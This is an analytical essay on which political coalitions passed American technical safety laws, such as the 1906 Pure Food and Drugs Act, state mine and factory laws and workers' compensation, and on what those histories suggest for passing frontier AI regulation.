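# The political coalitions that passed technical safety regulation, and what they suggest for frontier AI

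## What the question asks and what theories of regulation predict

Technical safety regulation is law that aims to prevent harm by requiring the maker or operator of a technology to test it, build it to a certain design, disclose facts about it or limit its use. Under American law, a drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it. Carmakers must meet federal standards for brakes and seat belts. The maker of a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before producing it. Each of these requirements began as a bill that needed a majority in both chambers of Congress, often after the industry concerned had defeated earlier versions.

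A few American states have now put similar duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the writing on such rules concerns what to test, who should do the testing, and when. A plainer question is who got the older safety rules through a legislature. It matters for AI whether that was labor, consumer groups, people worried about national security, the industries themselves, or some mixture.

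### Who can pass a bill and who can stop one

Labor groups, such as the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, represent people who work with or near a hazard. Consumer groups act for buyers and users. Consumer Reports, for example, tests products and then lobbies about them. Security groups, such as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, base their arguments on the danger that a hostile state or a terrorist will exploit a technology. Industry groups, such as the US Chamber of Commerce, represent firms that make, sell or use the technology. Industry is rarely united, though, because a rule that hurts one firm may help its competitor.

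Many important actors belong to none of these four groups. Agency officials draft bills and testify for them. Journalists expose hazards. Doctors, engineers and other professionals have standards and status to defend. Insurers pay when products injure people, and trial lawyers, who usually take a share of the damages they win, fight bills that would close the courts to their clients. Some of these actors also do the work of a regulator after a law passes. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from a technology policy research group, treats doctors and insurers as a second line of defense behind the FDA, because they can refuse to recommend or cover a drug that the agency approved too easily.

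An American bill can fail at four points. In committee, the chair may decline to hold a vote, and most bills end there without anyone having to oppose them in public. On the floor, leaders must schedule the bill and a majority must support it; in the US Senate, most bills also need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate. The second chamber must then pass the same text, which gives opponents another committee and another set of members to persuade. Finally, the president or governor can veto the bill, as California's governor did in 2024 after both chambers passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill.

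The enacting coalition is the set of groups and legislators whose combined support carries a bill through all of these stages. A blocking coalition needs to win at only one of them. Counting a bill's supporters is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will pass, since a single opposed committee chair can stop a bill that has a long list of endorsements.

The case histories that follow therefore put the same five questions to each law:

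1. Who proposed it?
2. Who supplied the majority?
3. Who had blocked it before, and why did they give way?
4. Who shaped the text?
5. What did the supporters concede?

The answers can be five different groups of people. A chemist in a government bureau may propose a law that farm-state legislators vote for and a trade association's lawyers largely write. The question about blockers is the most useful because answering it requires comparing laws that passed with attempts that failed. If a union backed a bill that failed in one Congress and passed in the next, the union's support alone cannot explain why it passed, so something else must have changed.

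Each theory of regulation tends to answer one or two of these questions, so several can hold for the same statute. According to the traditional public-interest theory, governments regulate to correct market failures. Posner (1974) pointed out in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that regulation should then be concentrated in monopolistic industries and in those that impose costs on outsiders, but that researchers had not found this pattern. Rival theories start with who gains from regulation and who can organize.

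### Collective action and capture

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act together to advance it, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal. Clean air, for example, benefits both those who campaigned for it and those who did not. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no visible difference, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and the work goes undone. Olson argued that a group can overcome this by coercing its members, as a union does when a workplace requires membership, or by offering each member a separate benefit that non-members do not get. On this view, a large organization's political power is a by-product of its other activities.

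In a small group, a member who receives a fifth of the benefit may find it worthwhile to undertake the whole effort alone. But Olson expected even small groups to do less than the ideal amount, and their smaller members to free-ride on the largest.

Olson's theory predicts that the public a safety rule protects will be nearly absent from the lobbying for it, and that any large group that does appear will be an organization people joined for some other reason. A union that exists to bargain over wages, for example, can lobby on mine ventilation at little extra cost, so no one has to start a new group for people at risk from coal dust. Olson conceded in a footnote that his theory is of little use for studying religious and philanthropic groups. This is a real gap here, because donors and believers have paid for a good deal of safety advocacy, and it is hard to predict from a theory of self-interest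 when they will.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler extended the argument from who organizes to what they obtain. He held that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself, and that the rules operate mainly for its benefit. Industries want four things from the state: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Because subsidies attract new firms that would share the money, Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry. Voters do not stop this because each measure costs them too little to justify the effort of learning about it. Nor can a politician build a career on opposing such favors one by one, because the people mildly harmed by oil quotas, farm subsidies and unneeded shipyards do not form a party.

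One of Stigler's tests concerned a rule close to safety regulation, the limits every state placed on truck weights in the early 1930s, ostensibly to protect roads. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. The railroads' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving two or more railroad stations could carry 7,000 pounds and one serving a single station could carry 14,000. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, which means backing a rule because it burdens one's competitors more than oneself.

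Road quality also mattered, however, as we would expect if states wanted to protect their roads. Stigler's other test was weaker. He tried to predict the year each state began to license eleven occupations from each occupation's size and its concentration in cities. The two factors explained between 1 and 33 percent of the variation, depending on the occupation, and Stigler himself called the results "not robust".

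Capture now means a regulated industry's control of a rule, or of the agency that enforces it, for its own benefit. Stigler's article made the idea famous, although Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses of the article, starting with overclaiming. Stigler acknowledged that some rules, such as the heavy tax on whiskey and playing cards, plainly hurt the industry they bind, but he treated them as exceptions, whereas such rules may make up most of safety law.

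If Stigler is right, the regulated industry, or its strongest part, should support the bill before it passes. The bill should keep newcomers out through licenses or exemptions for existing products. It may also favor small firms, because legislators consider the number of firms affected. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas of 11.4 percent of their daily intake and the largest received 3.8 percent.

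Sam Peltzman softened this in 1976 with a small model in which an official chooses a price *p* to maximize political support *M(p, π)*. Support falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit *π*, which itself depends on the price. At the price that gives the industry its highest profit, a slight cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases every buyer. An official who cares about votes will therefore always make that cut, so the industry gets some of what it wants but never all of it. The same reasoning applies to the strictness of a safety standard. The model predicts a bargain that shifts with the strength of the two sides, but it is a weak guide to cases because nearly any statute looks like a bargain after it passes.

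### Wilson's table, with numbers

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, thought capture theory was too simple. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' web page on the resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation*. The book covered nine regulatory programs, and in the closing chapter Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few parties or on many. *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book (DeLong 1982), summarizes the four kinds of politics that result. The examples in the table come from a Stanford teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

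| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbor works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Most safety rules seem to belong at the top right. Suppose a rule costs each of five firms $200 million a year and prevents $15 of harm a year to each of 100 million people. The firms lose $1 billion a year, the public gains $1.5 billion, and the country is $500 million better off.

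Suppose each side could run a $20 million campaign that would shift the odds of passage by ten percentage points. A single firm could pay for the whole campaign against the rule and break even within a year, because a tenth of its $200 million annual stake is $20 million. The campaign for the rule would cost the public 20 cents a head and bring each person an expected $1.50 a year, so everyone should want it. But one person's 20 cents moves the odds by a billionth, which is worth about a millionth of a cent to that person and is too little to get the public to organize as the firms do.

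Yet such laws do pass. Wilson credited the policy entrepreneur, who may be a senator looking for a cause, an activist, or sometimes an official. This person draws attention to a diffuse interest, usually with the help of a scandal, and makes the industry appear to be defending harm. The entrepreneur needs the public's attention for a while, but not its money. If he is right, we should find a named champion who took up the issue before it was popular, heavy press coverage, an industry that opposed the bill and gave way late, and supporters who dispersed after the signing.

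The example also shows how easily a rule can move from one cell to another. If all five firms bear the same cost, they may raise prices and recover the $1 billion from the same 100 million people, at $10 each. Each person still comes out $5 ahead, the firms have little left to fight about, and the politics becomes majoritarian. Passing on the cost is easier when a rule applies uniformly across the whole market, which is one reason a firm may oppose a state safety law and accept a national one with nearly the same content. Alternatively, if one of the five firms already does what the rule requires, it pays nothing while each of its rivals pays $200 million, and a fifth of the blocking coalition's money moves to the other side.

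DeLong relays an awkward question from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, about the common case in which no one knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Frontier AI is such a case, because both the likelihood of a catastrophe and the burden of preventing one are in dispute. The same bill can therefore look like cheap insurance to one legislator and a tax on an entire industry to another. Much of the lobbying will then be about which cell the bill belongs in.

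Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy, while the political scientist Theodore Lowi's scheme classifies policies by the kind of coercion they involve. So the same statute can face one kind of politics when Congress creates it and another when Congress revises it. By the time of a revision, firms have spent money on compliance and may want to keep newcomers from avoiding that expense.

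### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed rules in the Carter administration, had expected to find regulators who knew no economics and businesses begging for relief. Instead, many of the regulators knew quite a bit of economics, and some companies feared he would succeed in abolishing the costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal liquor while the legal shops were shut.

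Yandle gave the theory its clearest form in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), which claims that lasting social regulation needs both "Baptists", who supply a public moral case, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit and help pay the political costs. Baptists might happily ban drinking on Sunday, but bootleggers want to ban only the selling. Evidence of the bootleggers' influence should therefore appear in a regulation's details, especially in rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result and rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones.

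Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers to remove sulfur from its smoke, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this. So did eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, because the rule removed western coal's advantage of being cleaner. He also cites the protection of the northern spotted owl, which ended logging on more than five million acres of federal forest and raised the price of lumber. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, reported that its first-quarter earnings rose 81 percent in 1992.

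The scrubber case is stronger evidence than the Weyerhaeuser case because a coal lobby had a stake in the wording. Weyerhaeuser's profit shows only that the company gained, and some firm gains from almost any rule. Yandle remarked that once people learn the theory they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. He meant this as praise, but it is also the main objection to the theory. For a case to count as evidence, the profiting group must have worked for the bill before it passed, and an earlier version without that group's support should have failed. Few accounts of bootleggers check the second condition.

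The moral arguments that succeed also change over time. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), in which a later regulatory economist applies the theory to experience in several administrations, reports that the alliance recurs everywhere but that the winning moral case varies dramatically with who holds power. A consumer-protection argument that persuades one administration may fail with the next, which would respond to a national security argument instead.

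### Officials and disasters

Officials have aims of their own, which the theories so far leave out by treating the state as simply meeting groups' demands. Yandle's 1983 essay described regulators as trying to minimize the consequences of their mistakes, the cost of enforcement, and conflict with legislators. Simple uniform rules help with all three, even when they are an expensive way to reduce harm.

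Wilson reached a similar view of agencies by looking at them from the inside. DeLong recounts that Wilson found officials less interested in expansion than in avoiding catastrophe and ridicule. For an FDA official, catastrophe meant birth defects from a drug such as thalidomide, not the deaths of patients who went without a medicine still under review. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration got into more trouble over split toilet seats and a booklet warning farmers about slippery manure than over any of its important decisions. Wilson also thought officials' choices owed much to their professional training and what they had learned in college.

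If officials are the driving force behind a law, the bill should resemble a draft the agency wrote years earlier, the agency should have built its own supporters among scientists or professional societies, and the final text should give the agency powers it had asked for. This account explains well who proposed and wrote a law, but it is weak at explaining how the bill won a majority, since agencies have no votes in Congress.

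It also does not explain the timing of regulation. Political scientists account for it with the focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or scandal that moves a problem to the top of the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, meant rare events that strike a particular place or community and that officials and the public learn about at the same moment. Officials can then no longer manage the news, and groups that had been losing the argument gain a chance to reopen it.

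American steamboats are an early case. On July 28, 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River after racing a competitor, and dozens of people died. Thirty-three days later Congress enacted a law that required boiler tests, licenses for pilots and engineers, and a set number of lifeboats. A vaguer law, of 1838, had followed an explosion near Cincinnati that killed about 150. But boilers kept exploding throughout the fourteen years between the two laws, and most of the explosions produced no statute. Anyone who starts from a law and looks back for a disaster will nearly always find one, so finding one is weak evidence that the disaster caused the law.

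The AI Now Institute tells the history of the FDA as a series of scandals, each followed by a statute, starting with the journalists' exposés that preceded the 1906 food and drug law. To learn whether the scandals caused the laws, we need to know what the pending bills looked like the month before each scandal, who was blocking them, and whether comparable scandals led to no law. If Birkland is right about how disasters matter, bills that had been stuck for years should pass within months of a disaster, with little change in the groups supporting them but a change in the behavior of those who had blocked them. Harms that build up slowly, or that only specialists can detect, should not have this effect.

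### Lessons already drawn for AI

Several writers have compared AI with earlier regulated industries, and most focus on how an agency should work. The idea of an "FDA for AI" has been in circulation since at least 2017. It appeals to people because of pre-market review, which requires a company to notify an agency, or get its approval, before selling a product. The AI Now Institute gathered former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to examine the comparison, and many of them concluded that AI did not need an FDA in that exact form. They valued the FDA's power to keep a product off the market and the large amount of information that companies must produce to get approval. They doubted that the method suits a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. They also worried about regulatory capture, since by one 2022 estimate, fees from the companies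 under review pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work.

AI Now's report discusses politics mostly through the people who made the proposal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale, and Microsoft also lobbied for licensing. AI Now asks whether a license would bring real scrutiny or simply favor the companies already on top, which is Stigler's question about entry. The report's introduction, written in July 2024, describes pre-market rules as a distant prospect and attributes this to a lack of political will, a phrase that lumps together everything the five questions are meant to separate.

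*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, deals mainly with antitrust, liability and incident reporting, but its first lesson is about how bipartisan support can break down. In 2015, about three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2018, 64 percent of Republicans believed that social media platforms favored liberal views, and the parties came to want opposite reforms of the same law. Michael Frank, who wrote the paper, expected any AI bill that touches on content to lose bipartisan support in the same way. His prediction implies that an AI bill must avoid content to pass, which can be tested against the bills that have passed since.

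*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025), by the Stanford economist Steven Callander, makes the fullest political argument. It applies Olson to a young industry and describes regulation as a race. Legislators can learn what harm a technology does only by letting firms deploy it, but meanwhile the industry gains the political power to block regulation. That power depends on how many voters rely on the industry, how those voters are spread across electoral districts, public sympathy, and money. Market size does not translate directly into any of these. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 American elections.

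Callander recommends giving an agency authority over AI early, or keeping the industry's money separate from its jobs and its popular products, so that no single bloc holds every source of influence. Legislators would also learn more from a divided industry, since rival firms have reasons to expose one another's weak points. But Callander's policymaker is a single public-spirited person who runs out of time, so the argument leaves out the subject of this report, which is how a legislature assembles a majority from members who disagree about whether there is a race at all. If Callander is right that time is limited, though, it matters a great deal whether the earlier safety laws passed while their industries were still small, or only after some of the largest firms had changed sides.

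## Votes and adoption dates: the 1906 food and drug law, mines and factories

Theories of regulation make different predictions about who supports the safety bills that pass, and two kinds of statistics can help decide between them. Roll-call analysis relates legislators' recorded votes to the interests, party and ideology of the people they represent. Where many states considered the same kind of law, researchers can also compare the dates of adoption. If unions helped to pass mine safety laws, for example, states with strong unions should have adopted them first. Economic historians have applied both methods to the decades around 1900, when American governments wrote their first broad rules for food, drugs, mines and factories.

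### Sixteen years of stalled food bills

In the 1870s and 1880s, new products began to undercut old ones. Margarine was cheaper than butter, and baking powder made with alum undersold the kind made with cream of tartar. Beef from the big Chicago slaughterhouses traveled east in refrigerated rail cars and took business from local butchers. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap 2006) describes how the threatened producers turned to government for help.

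Laws aimed at a single product could pass. In 1886 dairy farmers obtained a federal tax of two cents a pound on margarine, with yearly fees of $600 for manufacturers and $48 for retailers. Cattlemen and eastern butchers supported an 1891 meat inspection law, which they hoped would hurt the Chicago packers. The packers supported it too, because they needed inspected meat to sell abroad.

A general law against adulterated food had a better public case than either. Government chemists kept finding watered milk, lard mixed with cottonseed oil, and preservatives missing from the labels, and shoppers could not detect any of these. There was much less evidence that such food was killing people. Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, but only half of these laws assigned enforcement to an agency, and out-of-state sellers could avoid them by shipping goods in unopened packages.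 The laws also differed from state to state, so national wholesalers asked Congress for a single standard.

The leading advocate within the government was Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA. His bureau had published studies of adulteration since 1887 and expected to enforce any federal law. Some state food officials opposed a federal law because the bureau's enforcement might leave them with nothing to do. They also distrusted Wiley's ties to certain manufacturers.

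No general food and drug bill became law until 1906. Senator Paddock of Nebraska introduced one in 1890, claiming support from grocers, druggists, farm organizations and state legislatures. A weakened version passed the Senate in 1892, but cottonseed oil producers defeated it in the House. Its strongest advocates were the producers' rivals, the corn and hog farmers. Baking powder makers then disagreed over the wording. Those using cream of tartar wanted language that would put alum at a disadvantage, and those using alum wanted a guarantee against it, so by 1900 any wording would have antagonized one side or the other.

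Whiskey divided the states. Distillers of straight whiskey in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania were losing sales to cheaper blends from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. They favored a clause requiring blends to be labeled with their contents. The blenders' trade association feared the clause would expose its members' secret recipes and fought every bill that contained it.

The longest dispute was over patent medicines, branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public and that often contained alcohol or opiates. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which campaigned against alcohol, wanted the law to cover them. So did the American Medical Association, partly because the remedies were dangerous and partly because they competed with doctors. The manufacturers thought such a law would practically destroy their trade, and newspapers that depended on medicine advertising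 sided with them.

These opponents had little in common beyond opposing the bill. Because it covered all food and drugs, the opponents of each clause joined in one blocking coalition. In Yandle's theory, firms that profit from a rule are useful allies for moral campaigners. Here those firms also hurt the campaign, because each drew its competitors into opposing the bill.

### The exposés of 1905 and the votes of 1906

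In the autumn of 1905, *Collier's* magazine ran a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams on patent medicines. Adams estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on them that year and would swallow large amounts of alcohol and narcotics in the process. In November, Mark Sullivan described in the same magazine how manufacturers used their power over newspapers to defeat state regulation. Wiley grew close to Adams during the research, and his bureau supplied reform groups with chemical analyses of the medicines. The American Medical Association reprinted Adams's articles for doctors, and women's groups flooded Congress with petitions.

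President Theodore Roosevelt asked for a food and drug law in his annual message in December 1905, and Senator Weldon Heyburn of Idaho introduced a bill the next day. According to EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act*, Senator Nelson Aldrich, a powerful Republican, saw that public opinion had changed and decided to let the bill come to a vote. The Senate passed it 63 to 4 on February 21, 1906. Distillers and food processors opposed the bill through long hearings in the House, which passed it 241 to 17 on June 23. The dates and counts for both votes are from Voteview, a database of votes in Congress. The FDA's *The Long Struggle for the Law* describes Roosevelt as a latecomer to the cause who used his influence in 1906 to keep Congress from adjourning without passing a law.

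Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* probably mattered less to the food and drug bill than people suppose. It described spoiled meat and filthy floors in the Chicago packing plants, although Sinclair mainly wanted to make readers angry about the treatment of immigrant workers. A magazine had serialized it earlier, but the book came out only in late February 1906, at about the time of the Senate vote. It led directly to the Meat Inspection Act, which set sanitary standards for companies shipping meat across state lines. Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana introduced the measure, and Congress revised it and attached it to a bill funding agriculture, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Roosevelt signed both it and the Pure Food and Drugs Act on June 30.

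Food and drug bills had failed for sixteen years, but only 21 members of Congress voted against the 1906 law. Opponents had relied on keeping such bills from reaching a recorded vote, and the exposés made that harder. The law closely resembled a bill that had failed in 1903, so its supporters do not seem to have won their majority through large concessions. Birkland's account of focusing events would predict this pattern, although the shock here was a set of magazine articles about a harm that had been going on for decades.

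### Two Senate votes compared

Law and Libecap tested this history with the only two relevant Senate roll calls they could find. On March 3, 1903, senators voted on whether to take up the Hepburn-Hansbrough bill, which resembled the later law. In February 1906, they voted to pass the law itself. If the exposés broke the deadlock, hostile producers should have clearly influenced only the first vote, and reform groups only the second.

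For each vote they estimated a probit model, which shows how each factor changes the probability that a senator votes yes, with the other factors held constant. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they used features of each senator's state. For example, the value of patent medicines made there per person represents the medicine companies, and WCTU dues collected per 1,000 people represent organized reformers. The table gives the main coefficients. A positive number means that the factor made a yes vote more likely.

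| Factor | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent-medicine production per person | −0.73** | −0.20 |
| State makes blended whiskey | −6.76** | −0.26 |
| State makes straight whiskey | 2.23** | 1.94** |
| Physicians per 1,000 people | 0.14 | 0.63* |
| WCTU dues per 1,000 people | 1.30 | 3.87** |
| Senator is a Republican | 0.51 | 1.89* |

*\*\* significant at the 5 percent level or better; \* significant at the 10 percent level.*

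The results match the prediction. Patent-medicine and blended-whiskey interests had a significant negative effect in 1903 and none in 1906. WCTU dues had no significant effect in 1903 and a large one in 1906. Senators from the straight-whiskey states favored the law both times, and coming from one raised the probability of a yes vote by about 40 percentage points. Party affiliation began to matter in 1906, which Law and Libecap attribute to pressure from Roosevelt.

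The marginal effect of Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) dues in 1906 was 0.77, and the standard deviation of dues across senators' states was 0.20. A senator from a state one standard deviation above the average was therefore about 15 percentage points (0.77 × 0.20) more likely to vote yes. For physicians in 1906, the coefficient is a safer guide than the marginal effect, which is printed as −0.04 although the coefficient is positive. Most of the other rows imply a marginal effect near +0.13, the number printed one line lower, so the table's entries are probably misaligned by one row.

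The evidence is weaker than the significance levels imply. There are only two votes, and the first was a procedural vote at the end of a Congress, when some senators may have voted no because time had run out. The coefficient of −6.76 for blended whiskey is so large that probably none of the six senators from those three states voted yes, in which case the model cannot estimate how strong the effect was.

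Absent senators are a bigger problem. Law and Libecap report that 71 percent of senators voted yes in 1906, but the vote was 63 to 4, which is 94 percent of those voting. Since 63 is about 70 percent of the whole Senate, they seem to have counted absent senators as not voting yes. If so, the 1906 model mostly explains which senators were present to vote. Attendance may still reflect political pressure, because a senator pressed by both sides has a good reason to miss the vote.

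The WCTU coefficient rose by 2.57 between the two votes, but the rise could easily be chance. The standard errors are 0.95 and 1.34, so the standard error of the change is about 1.6 if the two estimates are independent. The figures are consistent with the history of the exposés, and the history is the stronger evidence.

The law disappointed most of the groups that had wanted it. Wiley tried to enforce it in ways that favored straight whiskey and foods without preservatives, but he resigned after a few years of controversy, and his successors did not share his preferences. The patent-medicine companies, which had provoked the public, escaped the law almost entirely because a 1912 amendment required the government to prove that a false claim was fraudulent. The worst gaps in the drug rules remained until Congress replaced the law in 1938. Stigler's theory explains fairly well which producers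 lobbied in 1906, but much less well who benefited.

### Who pushed for mine and factory laws

States were mainly responsible for workplace safety until well into the twentieth century, which gives us many more cases to compare. Pennsylvania regulated its anthracite mines in 1869, and every other major coal state had followed by 1912. Massachusetts appointed the first factory inspectors in 1879, and forty of the forty-eight states had provided for them by 1930. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, asked whether large employers had resisted these laws, submitted to them or used them against smaller competitors. Each possibility implies something different about states where the average mine or factory was large.

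| | Timing of the law | Number of rules | Spending on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If reformers imposed rules on large employers* | Earlier | More | Unclear |
| *If large employers resisted* | Later | Fewer | Less |
| *If large employers raised rivals' costs* | Earlier | More | More |
| **Found in coal mining** | No effect | Perhaps fewer | Less |
| **Found in factories** | Earlier | No data | No data |

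States with more union chapters or larger workplaces tended to pass safety laws sooner. Among coal states, the year of the first law has a correlation of −0.55 with the number of miners' union chapters in 1880 and −0.4 with average mine size. For factory inspection, the correlations are −0.35 with union chapters and −0.51 with average factory size. These correlations cannot show which factor made the difference, because industrial states tended to have strong unions, large employers and many workers all at once.

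To separate the effects of unions and workplace size, Fishback estimated the chance that a state without a law would adopt one in any given year. In coal mining, a one-standard-deviation increase in union chapters raised that chance by 40 to 47 percent, and the size of the mines had no effect. In manufacturing, a one-standard-deviation increase in average factory size, about five workers, raised the chance of a factory-inspector law by about a quarter, and unions made no measurable difference. Many union leaders around 1900 did not want such laws because they expected business to control the legislature and write the rules. They preferred to organize workers and bargain directly.

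Coal operators had more success after the first laws passed. Fishback counted how many of thirteen standard rules, such as insulating electric wires or testing for gas every day, each coal state had enacted between 1902 and 1930. States with larger mines had slightly fewer, though the result is too weak to rely on. The evidence on inspection spending is clearer. After he allowed for fixed differences between states, an increase of 36 workers in a state's average mine was associated with 64 cents less inspection spending per miner (in 1967 dollars), when most states were spending only a dollar or two. Large mines may be cheaper to inspect per miner, but safety reformers were asking for more money, and other studies have found that higher inspection budgets reduced accidents.

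State histories also suggest resistance. When Colorado revised its mining law in 1913, large operators dominated the committee that wrote it, and the new law mostly codified what they already did. West Virginia's chief inspector from 1908 owned several mining properties and later led a coal operators' association. In 1910, 159 of the 163 prosecutions under that state's mining law were of miners, not owners or managers. Miners broke some rules because the rules made their work harder for no extra pay, and employers seem to have welcomed the state's help in disciplining them.

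Large accidents had less effect on mining regulation than we might expect. A disaster can put a bill on the agenda without weakening the people who blocked the last one. Historians of mining have argued that big explosions led to stricter laws, but when Fishback added a measure of large accidents to his analysis of rules and budgets, its effect was always small and insignificant. West Virginia revised its law in 1907 after a series of explosions, but the operators played a major part in writing the revision. After two more explosions the chief inspector began to advocate reform, and the legislature rejected all his recommendations.

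The Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, which killed 146 garment workers in New York City, had a greater effect. New York passed a series of fire rules and quadrupled its spending on labor matters over the next four years. But *The New York Times* complained in 1916 that factories had committed 3,711 violations of the new rules on stairways, that only 246 owners had complied, and that the state had begun two prosecutions.

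Fishback offers two explanations, which he presents as his own sense of the matter, for why large employers resisted regulation in coal but apparently not in manufacturing. The first is that coal employers were easier to organize. A mining law affected one industry, whose owners already belonged to associations that dealt with strikes and unions, and who often dominated the isolated places where they operated, whereas a factory law affected dozens of industries, many of them only slightly. That made it hard to assemble employers against a factory law.

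The other explanation is that mines and factories employed different workers. Coal mines employed no women, while many factory rules protected women and children, whom legislators were more willing to defend. Large manufacturers that no longer employed many women or children could support rules that mostly burdened firms that still did.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested statistically. The factory results fit two stories equally well, since reformers may have targeted states with large factories, or large factories may have wanted the laws. A case in Washington State suggests another motive. In 1902 the state's supreme court ruled that an employer could no longer escape paying for an injury by arguing that the worker had known about a missing safeguard and carried on working. Employers then helped pass a factory inspection law in 1903, largely because they hoped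 that an inspector's certificate of safety would protect them in court.

Cost also matters. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and better brakes on freight trains. The historian Mark Aldrich describes it as the first federal law intended mainly to make work safer. Regulators, railroad workers and some managers had campaigned for the equipment, and the railroads had begun to install it after 1888 because it also made them more productive. Safety was expensive in coal mining, where many companies were small and saw little return from it.

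### Workers' compensation

Under workers' compensation, an employer pays a fixed share of lost wages to a worker hurt on the job, whoever was at fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue. It is the clearest case in this period of old opponents uniting behind a law, though it is not technical safety regulation in the strict sense, because it changes what an accident costs the employer and leaves the employer to decide how to prevent one. State legislatures began to pass these laws in 1910, and forty-three states had one within about a decade.

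Before then, an injured worker had to prove in court that the employer had been negligent, and usually lost. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes how this system became a serious burden on employers too. Unions spent twenty years lobbying for laws that made it easier to sue, and the number of states with such laws for workers outside the railroads rose from seven in 1900 to twenty-three by 1911. Over the same years, workplace accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490, and premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance more than tripled after inflation.

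By 1910 each of the main groups expected to gain from a change:

- Employers would have predictable costs and fewer lawsuits. They could also recover some of the money through lower wages. Among nonunion coal miners, lower wages fully offset the higher benefits.
- Union members, whose wages fell much less, would receive larger and more certain payments. The American Federation of Labor had wanted to keep the lawsuits and weaken employers' defenses, but it changed its position in 1909 after seeing how little of the money reached injured workers.
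- Insurers would sell more insurance, because the law made employers cover everyone on the payroll. Premiums for workers' compensation rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920.

This bargain needed a statute to be binding, because courts refused to enforce a contract in which a worker gave up in advance the right to sue over an accident.

Employers accepted workers' compensation in exchange for workers giving up the right to sue. In 1904, Massachusetts unions insisted on keeping that right as part of any compensation bill, which ended what little chance the bill had. They then spent several years failing to get stronger liability laws, and some of their leaders came round to compensation. The state passed its compensation law in 1911. New Hampshire passed one the same year that let workers choose between benefits and a lawsuit after the accident, and only nineteen employers signed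 up.

The adoption dates support this account. Of the states that adopted workers' compensation before 1913, 64 percent already had a law restricting employers' defenses in 1910, compared with 25 percent of those that adopted it after 1916. With other factors held constant, such a law raised the chance of adoption in any given year by 7.9 percentage points. Union strength had the largest effect of any factor that Fishback and Kantor measured, and large, productive manufacturers also sped adoption. State labor departments, the insurance lobby and the danger of a state's industries made no difference once the analysis included the other factors.

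That last result fits poorly with the public-interest theory, since the states with the most dangerous factories did not act first. States that gave Roosevelt more votes in his 1912 Progressive campaign for president did adopt sooner, so reform sentiment had some effect.

The alliance had limits. Farmers stayed neutral only after legislators left farm workers out. In Missouri, lawyers who made their living from accident suits used the political process to delay a compensation law. The legislature passed one in 1919, but voters rejected compensation three times before approving it in 1926. Unions and insurers agreed on the principle of compensation but fought hard over who would profit from it. When unions asked the state to sell the insurance itself, insurers turned from allies into opponents. Seven states still set up a public insurance monopoly, usually after an election changed which party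 or faction held power.

The laws, together with stricter liability rules, also made large firms suddenly interested in safety, according to Aldrich. Companies put guards on machines, set up safety departments and founded the National Safety Council in 1913. Small firms improved less because they paid much the same insurance premium whatever their accident record.

### Who gained from federal workplace rules

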